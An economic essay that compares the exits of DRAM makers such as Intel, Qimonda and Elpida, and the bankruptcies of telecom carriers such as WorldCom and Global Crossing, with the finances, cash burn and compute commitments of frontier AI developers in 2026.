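Producers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, have had to pay for a new generation of chips every few years, whereas steel hardly changed in 40 years. More than 20 companies made DRAM in 1995. According to Money Today (2026), Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominated the market after several price wars. Producers with high costs generally left first, though some weak ones held on for years because they had no other business or creditors rescued them.

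### Why memory resembles frontier AI

DRAM chips from different producers are nearly interchangeable, so customers choose mainly on price. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) lists eight generations between 1970 and 1991, each with four times the capacity of the last. A firm that was late with a new generation could lose its sales within months. AI models differ more than memory chips do, but they also go out of date quickly, and developers have to spend heavily on the next generation while demand grows.

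Research and the factory make up most of a chip's cost. Suppose they cost $3 a chip, and materials and labour cost $1. If the price falls to $2, the producer loses $2 on each chip it sells, but it would lose $3 by leaving the factory idle. So it keeps producing, as its rivals do, and the price stays low. It has to decide whether to leave when it must pay for the next generation's factory. An AI developer is in a similar position if its current model earns more than it costs to run, but not enough to pay for training the next one.

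### From Intel to Elpida

Intel sold the first commercial DRAM chip in 1970 and had more than 80% of the market in the 1970s. By the end of the decade it had about a dozen competitors, according to Commoncog, and by 1984 its share was down to 2–3%, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. Japanese producers had better factories. TrendForce cites an estimate that their yields, the proportion of chips that work, were up to 40% higher than those of American firms. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985 and lost $173 million the following year. It could turn to microprocessors, which were already profitable and growing.

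Mostek, another American pioneer, had about 11% of the market. Cadence's *The Great Escape, Part II* (2009) recounts that United Technologies bought Mostek for $345 million in 1979 and sold it for about $105 million in 1985. Mostek's next owners shut down the DRAM business, then earned about $450 million by licensing Mostek's patents. American companies that made chips for sale supplied the whole US DRAM market in 1975 but only 5% of it by 1986, according to the Cato Institute.

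The next group of exits followed a long fall in prices. Worldwide sales fell from more than $40 billion in 1995 to less than $10 billion in 2001, according to *US – Countervailing Duty Investigation of DRAMs* (Prusa, 2008). By Cadence's figures, producers lost $12 billion on sales of $14 billion in 1998. Texas Instruments sold its DRAM business to Micron that year. IBM left in 1999, after losses and write-offs of more than $2.5 billion in under four years. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses to form Elpida, and Mitsubishi's DRAM business joined in 2003. Toshiba sold its DRAM operation to Micron in 2002 and concentrated on flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

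Texas Instruments took part of its payment in Micron shares, then worth about $20 each, and later sold some for more than $90. Deals like this should make firms leave sooner, because a firm that sells its business for shares in a survivor can share in the survivor's gains without paying to stay in the contest.

In the next slump, the price of a one-gigabit chip fell from $6 to less than 60 cents by December 2008, according to The Shashi's *Elpida Memory*. The German producer Qimonda lost €1.5 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to WSWS (2009). Its majority owner, Infineon, agreed in principle with Portugal and the German state of Saxony to lend it €325 million. As the market worsened, Qimonda needed another €300 million, according to DW's *Qimonda Insolvency* (2009), but Saxony refused to pay more. Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. When it announced soon afterwards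 that it would close its American plant, DRAM prices in Asia rose by as much as 21%, according to Patrizio's *Memory Glut Claims Its First Big Victim* (2009).

Elpida survived that slump with the Japanese government's help. In the year to March 2011 it had record revenue of ¥514.3 billion but a profit of only ¥2.1 billion, according to The Shashi's *Filing for corporate reorganisation and the sale to Micron Technology (2012)*. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of ¥448 billion, or about $5.5 billion. In the quarter it filed, it had 12.6% of the market and slightly higher DRAM revenue than Micron, according to eWeek's *Micron to Buy Bankrupt Elpida Memory for $750 Million*. Micron then bought it for ¥60 billion in cash and agreed to a further ¥140 billion in instalments for Elpida's creditors.

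In the April–June quarter of 2013, shortly before Micron completed the purchase, Elpida made ¥39 billion on revenue of ¥130 billion. Its former president, Yukio Sakamoto, blamed the banks for not waiting. He had a point, although by then a sharply weaker yen was also helping Japanese exporters.

### Samsung's spending in downturns

Samsung is famous for investing while its competitors cut back. One explanation is that it was trying to outlast them, as the long-purse theory predicts a rich firm would. A simpler explanation is that new factories made its chips cheaper to produce.

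*Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) estimates that Samsung invested an average of $1.13 billion a year in DRAM between 1993 and 2000, 4.7 times the average of the four main Japanese producers. Samsung increased its chip investment in 1998 while competitors were reducing theirs, and its spending peaked in 2003, when theirs was lowest. Japanese companies had earlier used the same tactic against American ones by continuing to invest through the 1985–86 recession while the Americans cut back.

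Investing in a downturn saved Samsung money, and the saving would have been worth having even if no competitor ever left. Around 2000 the industry was moving from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers, the silicon discs it makes chips on. A 12-inch production line cost 1.7 times as much per wafer as an 8-inch line but produced 2.3 times as many chips from each, so the investment needed per chip fell by about 26%. Samsung ordered early, when suppliers were short of customers, and paid only 1.3 times as much, so its investment per chip fell by about 43%.

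Lower costs also let Samsung cut prices to a level at which its rivals lost money. Samsung concluded in internal assessments that losses on two generations of chips had left these rivals less able to compete in the next. Much of Shin's evidence comes from Samsung and its managers, who may have exaggerated how well the company planned its victory.

Before Samsung's memory business had low costs, it relied on support from the rest of the group, and it lost money for its first seven years. The Japanese producers also had wealthy parent companies. In 1987 the Samsung group had sales of $21.1 billion, compared with $23.6 billion at Hitachi and $20.2 billion at Toshiba. By the late 1980s, Japanese companies were turning to specialised chips with better margins, and Samsung had no comparable alternative. A wealthy parent may have been necessary, but it doesn't explain why Samsung outlasted Hitachi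 and Toshiba. Samsung's willingness to keep investing, and the lower costs that resulted, explain more.

A more recent downturn also suggests that deep reserves are not enough to drive rivals out, since SK Hynix and Micron both stayed in the market despite Samsung's cash. In 2022 Samsung refused to cut production, and analysts attributed its confidence to low costs in flash memory and about 110 trillion won of cash, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Memory Confident in No.1 Position... 'Super Gap' Without Production Cuts*. By early 2023 its chip business was losing an estimated 4 trillion won a quarter. KED Global's *Samsung prepares for DRAM upturn with bold investment* reports that Samsung then cut production but kept its investment at about 50 trillion won.

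### The rescue of Hynix

SK Hynix seemed likely to be one of the first producers to leave the market. In 1999 the South Korean government pushed Hyundai and LG into merging their chip businesses, and the new company, then called Hynix, had billions of dollars in debt when the market collapsed in 2001. Its creditors, including state-owned banks and some foreign ones, agreed to a $7 billion rescue that included swapping $2 billion of debt for shares. Micron offered $3.4 billion for the memory business in 2002, but Hynix's board rejected the offer. The Globalist reported at the time that Hynix was "going broke".

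After the rejection, Micron asked the US government to investigate the rescue as an unfair subsidy. The United States imposed a 44% duty on Hynix's chips in 2003, and Europe and Japan imposed duties of their own. The dispute at the World Trade Organization was about whether the Korean government had directed private creditors to help. Korea replied that foreign banks had charged Hynix the same interest as other borrowers. But Prusa points out that the banks might have found the loans attractive only because the government was supporting the company. The same problem would make it hard to distinguish a subsidy to an AI developer from an ordinary investment.

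A first ruling mostly favoured Korea and found that the United States hadn't separated the harm Hynix did from the effects of Samsung's exports and weak demand. An appeal in 2005 left the duty in place. By then the duty mattered little, because Hynix was supplying American customers from a factory in Oregon, according to The Register, and sending other chips to their plants abroad. It also moved some production to China.

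Price fixing, like the subsidy, helped keep weak producers in business. By late 2003, investigators had discovered that all the major DRAM makers had met regularly over three years to fix prices. Higher prices reduced every producer's losses, so the scheme probably prolonged the contest between them.

Hynix also became a better manufacturer. A senior Samsung engineer joined it in 2001 and introduced Samsung's production methods. Shin, relying partly on an interview with the engineer, considers this crucial to Hynix's recovery. From 2004 Hynix was the second-largest DRAM producer. It needed help again in 2009, when IEEE Spectrum reported that shareholders were offering 500 billion won and more time to repay its debts. The SK group later bought it. In early 2025, as SK Hynix, it briefly overtook Samsung in DRAM revenue because it led in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI chips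 use.

This case fits the earlier theory that lenders might keep an indebted firm in the contest by forgiving part of its debt. It also shows how much the order of exit can depend on a backer's decision. Hynix, Qimonda and Elpida all received offers of help around 2009, but only Hynix had backers who kept paying until it could support itself.

### The survivor's prize

Micron's results after it bought Elpida are a misleading guide to what survivors gained. The company went from a $1.03 billion loss in financial year 2012 to a $1.19 billion profit in 2013, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Elpida*. But the profit included a one-off accounting gain of nearly $1.5 billion, recorded because Micron had paid less for Elpida than its assets were worth.

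SK Hynix's operating margins, which include its flash memory business, give a better idea of how much the prize has varied.

| Period | Operating profit or loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 30% |
| 2016 | 19% |
| 2018 | 52% |
| 2019 | 10% |
| 2023 | −24% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 80% |

Samsung's chip division and Micron also kept about half of their revenue as operating profit in 2018, and both lost money in 2023. Having only three large producers made good years very profitable but didn't prevent losses in bad ones.

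The latest boom is due more to AI than to the exits. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was close to $200 billion, almost five times the figure a year earlier, while the amount of memory sold rose by only about 4%. The average price reached $1.90 a gigabit, compared with a peak of $1 in 2018, according to Counterpoint Research. Competition among more producers might have brought prices down sooner, but the market also had three large producers in 2023, when all of them lost money.

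A company deciding in 2001 whether to leave also could not have put much value on a boom 25 years away. At 10% interest, even a certain $100 billion of profit in 2026 was worth only about $9 billion in 2001.

### New Chinese capacity

High profits have also attracted competition. The Chinese producer CXMT had 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, and a gross margin of 89.5% (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). Gross margin leaves out research and some other costs, so it isn't comparable with SK Hynix's 80%. Still, CXMT began mass production only in 2019 and is already earning some of the profits that other producers spent decades competing for.

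In 2009 the analyst Nam Hyung Kim told IEEE Spectrum that he had never believed the industry would shrink to two or three companies, since new producers replaced the old ones whenever DRAM became profitable. He expected a Chinese entrant within five years. It took about ten, and in the meantime the industry nearly shrank to three producers. But he was right that the survivors aren't permanently protected when competitors leave.

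Money Today warns that CXMT and the Taiwanese producer Nanya could use their profits to expand and cause another glut. That may take some time, since most new factories won't open until 2028, 凤凰网 reports. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. When prices fall, CXMT may be hard to drive out, because Chinese public investors have supported it.

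### Costs, cash and alternatives

A producer's size was a poor guide to when it would leave. Samsung has been the largest for most of the time since 1992 and is still in the market. Intel was once the largest but had only a few per cent of the market when it left. Elpida was slightly larger than the company that bought it.

Qimonda is the clearest test of whether cash or costs mattered more. In June 2008 it had €630 million in cash, far more than its Taiwanese rivals and about as much as Hynix or Elpida. Yet it failed first, which the research firm iSuppli, quoted by Evertiq, blamed on its high costs. The €630 million would have covered less than four months of losses at that year's rate, but it lasted somewhat longer because part of the loss was the falling value of equipment Qimonda had already paid for.

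Elpida's failure better fits the view that the firm with the least money leaves first, because it was making large profits within a year and a half after filing for bankruptcy. The trucking study also favoured that view. Across the history of DRAM, though, high costs explain more of the exits, including Intel's and those of many American firms in the 1980s. The two causes often overlapped.

When a producer left DRAM depended partly on what else it could make. Intel, Texas Instruments and Toshiba gave up DRAM while they could still pay their debts, and moved their money and engineers to more promising chips. Qimonda and Elpida made little besides DRAM and carried on until they were insolvent. In the steel industry, diversified companies also closed plants more readily than specialists. A rich technology company with other uses for its chips and staff might therefore stop frontier training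 before a poorer developer that sells only AI models, unless the rich company's costs are low enough to make staying worthwhile.

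## Telecom: companies failed but their networks stayed

When Micron bought Elpida, the memory industry kept Elpida's factories but had one fewer competitor. After the telecom crash that began in 2000, solvent carriers often didn't get even that drop in competition, because some of their largest rivals went bankrupt and then came back with the same networks and a fraction of the debt.

### The fibre boom and bust

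The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened phone markets to new competitors just as the internet was spreading. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and describes the forecasts behind the boom as highly inaccurate. Companies spent more than $100 billion on fibre-optic cable across the United States between 1998 and 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). By 2002 the telecom sector owed nearly $1 trillion by some estimates, and had lost about $2 trillion in market value.

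WorldCom, the second-largest American long-distance carrier, planned for internet traffic to grow eightfold every year. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the findings of a committee of WorldCom's board, gives this as finance chief Scott Sullivan's later explanation for the company's spending. Traffic was roughly doubling each year. After two years it would be 4 times its starting level instead of the planned 64, so a network built for the plan would be about 6% full.

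In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that less than 3% of installed fibre was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste, because most of a cable's cost is in digging the trench, so companies deliberately laid spare strands. But new equipment let each strand carry far more traffic, which added to the glut. Wholesale prices on the busiest routes fell by roughly 90% in about three years. A cable costs little to run once it is laid, so its owner gains by selling spare capacity at almost any price, like the DRAM producer with a finished factory.

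### Global Crossing and WorldCom

Global Crossing, founded in 1997, built a network that linked more than 200 cities in 27 countries but never made a profit, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Its market value reached $50 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion in debt (UPI, 2003). Two Asian companies first offered $750 million for control. One of them, ST Telemedia of Singapore, later paid $250 million for 61.5% of the company. Converge Digest reported that bankruptcy cut Global Crossing's long-term debt and convertible preferred stock from roughly $11 billion to $200 million.

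At that price, the whole company was worth about $600 million, including its remaining debt. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* estimates that the network had cost nearly $4 billion to build, so the new owners got it for about 15% of that. Few customers left during the bankruptcy. Light Reading reports that revenue fell by only 6% in 2003, to $2.93 billion, even though the company was in bankruptcy for most of the year.

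WorldCom's bankruptcy filing in July 2002 was the largest in American history up to then. That month, the head of the Federal Communications Commission told Congress that he didn't expect a crisis in phone or internet service, AP reported. The creditors had good reason to keep the network running. One of their representatives valued the company at $12–15 billion as a working business and $4 billion if broken up, in testimony printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The WorldCom Case* (2004). WorldCom came out of bankruptcy in April 2004 as MCI. Its debt had fallen from $41 billion to about $6 billion, which saved it $2.1 billion a year in interest, against revenue of about $21 billion, according to The Washington Times (2004).

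Rivals complained that this would let MCI undercut them. William Barr, then Verizon's general counsel, told the senators that MCI would have debt equal to 22% of its annual sales, compared with an industry average of 85%. MCI's bankruptcy lawyer, Marcia Goldstein, replied that MCI's debt would be about 41% of the company's value, compared with 30% at Verizon. Both could be right, since MCI's thin margins meant it was worth little relative to its large sales.

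Debt has less effect on prices than Barr implied. A carrier deep in debt, like one without debt, will accept any price that more than covers its running costs. Losing the debt mainly lets it survive low prices longer and invest in the meantime. The evidence that MCI started a price war is thin. Goldstein said MCI had lowered its profit forecasts because competitors were cutting prices, and in April 2004 an analyst told Network Computing that there was no sign of a price war yet, although he thought the rivals' complaint was legitimate. There is better evidence that companies cut prices on their way into bankruptcy. Beresford and colleagues found that new entrants and failing companies had slashed their rates and forced WorldCom to reduce its own.

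MCI and Global Crossing continued as separate companies after bankruptcy until other carriers bought them. Verizon bought MCI in 2006, and Level 3 bought Global Crossing in 2011, nearly ten years after Global Crossing's bankruptcy filing.

### How bankruptcy prolongs the contest

Suppose two companies each borrow $10 billion at 10% to build a network that costs $0.5 billion a year to run. While both networks operate, each brings in $0.9 billion a year, so each company loses $0.6 billion after interest. If one network closed, the other would bring in $2 billion and its owner would make $0.5 billion. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the other to give up.

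One of them does, and its creditors sell the network to a new owner for $2 billion. The new owner makes $0.4 billion a year at current prices, a 20% return, so it has no reason to leave. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, the new owner is a firm that profits even while both firms stay. The other company has outlasted its rival but still loses $0.6 billion a year. Its shareholders should now give up too. Both networks will then make money for their new owners, and prices will stay where they are.

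Companies that expect this should be quicker to give up, because a rival's failure is worth less to them. Suppose half of all failures put a new owner with the same costs in charge. For the two developers that each burn $20 billion a year for a $100 billion prize, a rival's failure is then worth only $50 billion on average, so each firm's quitting rate doubles to 40% a year. The first failure comes after 15 months on average, but it still takes an average of two and a half years for a competitor to disappear, so counting bankruptcies would overestimate how fast the field was shrinking. If a bankruptcy that left both firms competing also halved their burn, the wait for one to disappear would average five years from then on.

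An AI developer is harder to revive than a cable network. Bankruptcy can cancel its debts and some of its compute commitments, but the new owners must still pay to train the next model. Without the debt, they would be more patient than the old shareholders, but they might still decide that frontier training isn't worth the cost and use the chips to run existing models.

### WorldCom's accounting fraud

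WorldCom had signed long, fixed-price leases for network capacity, with heavy penalties for leaving early, so it still had to pay when traffic fell short. The payments were part of its line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, which made up about half of its total expenses. These leases resemble an AI developer's commitments to buy compute.

Beresford and colleagues found that WorldCom hid about $3.3 billion of line costs in 1999 and 2000, mostly by improperly using up reserves it had set aside for future bills. When the reserves ran out, it began recording line costs as investments. A $1 billion expense reduces this year's profit by $1 billion, but recording it as an asset that will last ten years reduces this year's profit by only $100 million.

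On 17 April 2001 a senior manager at WorldCom reported that his team had "turned over all the rocks" and couldn't reach the target for line costs. Nine days later, the company announced that line costs were only 42% of revenue. It had projected about 50%, and had closed much of the gap by recording $544 million of line costs as assets. An accounting manager had suggested something similar in July 2000, but two senior accountants had rejected the idea because they could find no support for it in accounting rules. In the second quarter of 2001 WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million, but it would have reported a loss of $401 million if it hadn't recorded line costs as assets.

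Internal auditors uncovered the entries in June 2002, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misrecorded $3.852 billion. Beresford and colleagues later identified $9.25 billion in improper entries: $0.9 billion for 1999, $3.9 billion for 2000, $3.6 billion for 2001 and $0.8 billion for early 2002. Many finance employees had known or suspected something was wrong, but few were willing to risk their jobs by objecting forcefully.

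The false figures may also have led a competitor to cut too deeply. Morton Bahr, president of the main telecom workers' union, told the senators that AT&T had said it must halve its network maintenance staff to match WorldCom's costs. The union had an interest in blaming WorldCom, and AT&T was under pressure for other reasons too. Still, an AI developer that trusted a rival's reported costs or safety record without checking them could make the same mistake.

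The case proves that managers under pressure can deceive a board and outside auditors for three years, but one case can't show how often that happens. Sprint sold into the same collapsing market and reported line costs averaging more than 49% of revenue. WorldCom's fraud also began in 1999, before the bust, so the threat of insolvency can't be the whole explanation. The company's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had promised investors rapid growth and borrowed heavily against his own shares, so a fall in the share price could have ruined him.

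### The price of a 3G licence

In the same period, European mobile operators spent enormous sums on third-generation (3G) licences, which only gave them permission to use radio frequencies for mobile internet services. The British auction ended on 27 April 2000 and raised £22.5 billion, or 2.5% of gross national product, according to Binmore and Klemperer (2002), who had helped to design it. Germany raised about €50 billion that August. In *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, Klemperer reports that revenue ranged from €20 per person in Switzerland to €650 in Britain, although the licences were worth similar amounts. He attributes much of the difference to auction designs that discouraged new bidders or made collusion easier.

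The six winners of German licences each paid about €8.4 billion, and two of them soon gave up. Quam, a venture of the Spanish and Finnish operators Telefónica and Sonera, closed in 2002, and its owners wrote off billions of euros. MobilCom abandoned its plans after France Télécom, a heavily indebted backer, stopped funding them, and it returned its licence in 2003. All six had paid about the same, so the fee can't explain why these two left. Unlike the four that stayed, they had no existing mobile networks in Germany.

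Suppose an operator has paid €8 billion for a licence it can't resell. Building the network will cost another €5 billion and bring in €6 billion. The operator will lose €7 billion in total if it builds and €8 billion if it doesn't, so it should build. It would make the same choice if the licence had been free.

Debt can change that. European Sources Online describes operators piling up debt to pay for their licences. If the operator in the example borrowed the whole €8 billion, it would need new investors to put up the €5 billion for the network. The finished business would be worth €6 billion, but the old lenders would have first claim on all of it. Nobody would invest, even though the network would be worth more than it cost to build. Economists call this debt overhang. If the lenders agreed to accept €0.5 billion, the investors would get €5.5 billion for their €5 billion, and the lenders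 would get something instead of nothing.

Bankruptcy can force such a deal on lenders who won't agree to it, which is roughly how a new owner acquired Global Crossing's network. An AI developer could face the same problem if it had borrowed to train its last model and needed new money for the next one.

### Fibre and AI chips

Fibre can last for decades, so cables laid in 1999 by companies that later went bankrupt were still useful once demand caught up. Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* questions whether AI spending will leave anything as durable. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* points out that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, now releases a new design every year instead of every two. An old chip may still work, but it loses value when a new one can do the same job with much less electricity.

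The investor Michael Burry thinks large technology companies are assuming that their chips will last too long. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, it reports an expense of $10 billion a year. If the chips are worthless after three years, the expense should have been $20 billion a year. Burry estimates that the companies will understate this expense by a total of about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach doubts the exact figure but agrees that the expense is understated. Understating it inflates profits much as WorldCom's entries did, though accounting rules allow companies to estimate how long their equipment will last and didn't allow what WorldCom did. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company spaces out its purchases so that its chips don't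 all become obsolete at once.

The short life of AI chips is bad for whoever paid for them, but it would help to end a glut. Suppose 40% of an industry's capacity is surplus, its equipment is evenly mixed in age, and nobody buys more. The surplus would take ten years to wear out if the equipment lasts 25 years, but only two if it lasts five. Replacing chips often also adds to the recurring costs that make AI a war of attrition, whereas a telecom carrier could wait for years with cables it had already laid.

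Alderson, in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, considers the fundamentals of the telecom and AI booms completely different. One difference is funding. *The Capex Cycle* (2026) finds that companies are paying for most of the AI build-out from their operating cash flow, whereas telecom companies borrowed heavily. If demand disappoints, fewer companies should therefore go bankrupt, though this is less reassuring for stand-alone developers, which have no cloud or advertising business to pay their bills.

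The closest equivalents to fibre are data-centre buildings, which can last for decades, and their connections to the power grid, which can take years to obtain. A buyer could fill a failed developer's buildings with new chips and be running sooner than if it built new ones. The developer's trained models would also survive, but they might be outdated within months, and its researchers could leave before the sale closed. Bankruptcy would therefore be more likely to preserve computing sites for other companies than to revive the developer as a competitor, as it did MCI.

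## Frontier developers in 2026: losses, reserves and exits so far

By December 2026 OpenAI was burning tens of billions of dollars a year, while its closest competitor, Anthropic, was near break-even. Google and Meta could pay for their AI work with advertising profits, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, was covering part of its AI costs by renting chips to rivals. Few developers had left the race, most of them through hiring deals, and none of the largest had gone bankrupt.

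### Profit, cash and stock pay

Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion in the first half of 2026 but took in more cash than it spent. SpaceX burned $16 billion in cash in the second quarter, although it reported an operating loss of only $143 million.

Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, traces most of Anthropic's loss to a non-cash charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became more valuable, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Without that and other charges, including stock pay, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its business brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent, including capital spending.

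SpaceX spent $18.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the second quarter, mostly for AI data centres, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. The cash left immediately, but the company will record the expense over the years it uses those assets.

OpenAI's loss also depends on the measure. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue reached $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, so it doesn't bring a company closer to running out of money, but it gives away part of the company, and staff may ask for cash instead if the share price falls.

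Revenue isn't fully comparable either. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while OpenAI might record $80 of revenue, which makes Anthropic look bigger even though the profit is the same.

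The operating results in this table are calculated after deducting stock pay. The figures for SpaceX, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta cover the whole company, and those for Alphabet and Meta come from their 2025 accounts.

| Developer | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Cash flow after capital spending | Cash and investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion (Q3 2026) | −$13.5 billion (Q3 2026) | −$45 billion (forecast for 2026) | Not public |
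| Anthropic | $16.8 billion (Q3 2026) | −$0.6 billion (Q3 2026) | $3.45 billion (first half of 2026) | Over $200 billion (estimate for late 2026) |
| SpaceX | $14.6 billion (Q3 2026) | $2.8 billion (Q3 2026) | −$16 billion (Q2 2026) | $100 billion (June 2026) |
| Alphabet | $403 billion (2025) | $129 billion (2025) | $73 billion (2025) | $127 billion (end of 2025) |
| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | $83 billion (2025) | $44 billion (2025) | $82 billion (end of 2025) |

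### Where returns are weak

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion. Adding revenue to burn gives a rough estimate of total spending, which would rise from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027. If OpenAI spent that much but revenue only doubled, it would burn $75 billion in 2027.

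There are reasons to doubt the revenue forecast. At the end of September, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, and it would have to average twice that in 2027 to meet the forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that the $50 billion rate was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier. But revenue grew by almost half in one quarter, and the adjusted loss on each dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

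Some of that growth came from price cuts that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls aggressive. The cuts don't fit the long-purse theory, because OpenAI was making heavy losses while Anthropic, its main rival, was near break-even. OpenAI was more likely trying to win customers than to drive Anthropic out.

Anthropic's business improved quickly in early 2026. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 it earned just over two dollars. By Mowshowitz's figures, it made an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 11%, but lost $567 million after stock-based compensation. Its returns were therefore borderline between weak and adequate.

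It is harder to tell whether Google and Meta earn enough from frontier AI to cover its cost, because neither publishes the full figure. Meta's operating profit in 2025 was nearly twice the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2026, so either company could cover losses on OpenAI's scale for years, though shareholders may not want them to.

In China, Alibaba and ByteDance also have large businesses outside AI, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Independent start-ups are much weaker. Zhipu's prospectus showed revenue of 191 million yuan and a loss of 2.36 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. MiniMax reported revenue of $53 million and a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of that year. Part of each loss was a paper charge like Anthropic's, but even without it, both companies lost several times their revenue. Both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised more than $500 million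 each. Their losses were small by American standards. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost as much every four days as MiniMax had in those nine months. A modest subsidy could therefore keep a Chinese start-up going for years.

### Compute that developers have promised to buy

Anthropic's cash flow is healthy partly because other companies have been buying chips for it in return for promised future payments. Its own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion in total, of which Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. Mowshowitz puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, evidently using a broader count.

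Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter. At that rate, it would take almost 20 years to spend the $441 billion in its contracts, so they make sense only if the company expects to grow enormously. Paid evenly over seven years, the $441 billion would come to $63 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which was equivalent to $67 billion a year. The seven years are an assumption, but over any plausible period, Anthropic could start losing money heavily if its growth stopped.

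Anthropic has also begun to buy some chips itself and put them in data centres that other companies run. This will require more cash up front, but Anthropic could rent out or sell the chips if it wanted to leave the race.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The difference suggests that much of the first figure was a plan OpenAI could change. According to Dina, a July 2026 presentation forecast that OpenAI would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, an average of more than $55 billion a year.

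### How long the money would last

A developer's runway is the time until its cash runs out:

runway = cash / yearly burn.

SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and investments at the end of June 2026, according to XTB. At its second-quarter burn rate of $16 billion, or $64 billion a year, that would last about 19 months, until early 2028. The money could last longer because SpaceX has since started to collect much more rent, but rising capital spending could use it up sooner. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) cites forecasts that this spending will rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028.

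Anthropic had $122 billion before its listing in November 2026, which raised more than $100 billion. Its business generated cash in the first half of the year, so it had no runway to calculate. If it burned $40 billion a year, as OpenAI expects to in 2027, $220 billion would last five and a half years.

OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, so only the runway from new funding is easy to calculate. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). At a burn rate of $40 billion a year, $11 billion would last a little over three months and $20 billion would last six.

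Investors seem to have objected mainly to the price, so OpenAI isn't necessarily about to run out of funding. To raise $40 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell about 3% of itself. If investors thought it was worth only $500 billion before the new money, it would have to sell about 7%. Existing shareholders would hate that, but the company could pay for another year.

Raising money on those terms every year would be harder, especially if each round led the next investors to wait for a lower price. OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until 2027, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A financial adviser told the Financial Times that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Dewatripont and Maskin's model predicts that these investors will keep paying.

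### Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and 01.AI

The first developers to leave did so while investors were still enthusiastic about AI. Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a personal chatbot. It later announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, with 40% of the training computation. Less than two weeks after that announcement, in March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. The rest of the company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Inflection left more because of its business prospects than because of any large technical gap, as would be expected in a war of attrition.

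Adept, which was building AI that could operate ordinary software, left the race in June 2024. Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team and licensed its technology. Adept said it would otherwise have had to put a lot of effort into raising money for its own large models. In August Google hired the two founders of Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and some of its researchers. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, part of which went to the start-up's investors. Character.AI kept its product and planned to rely more on other developers' models.

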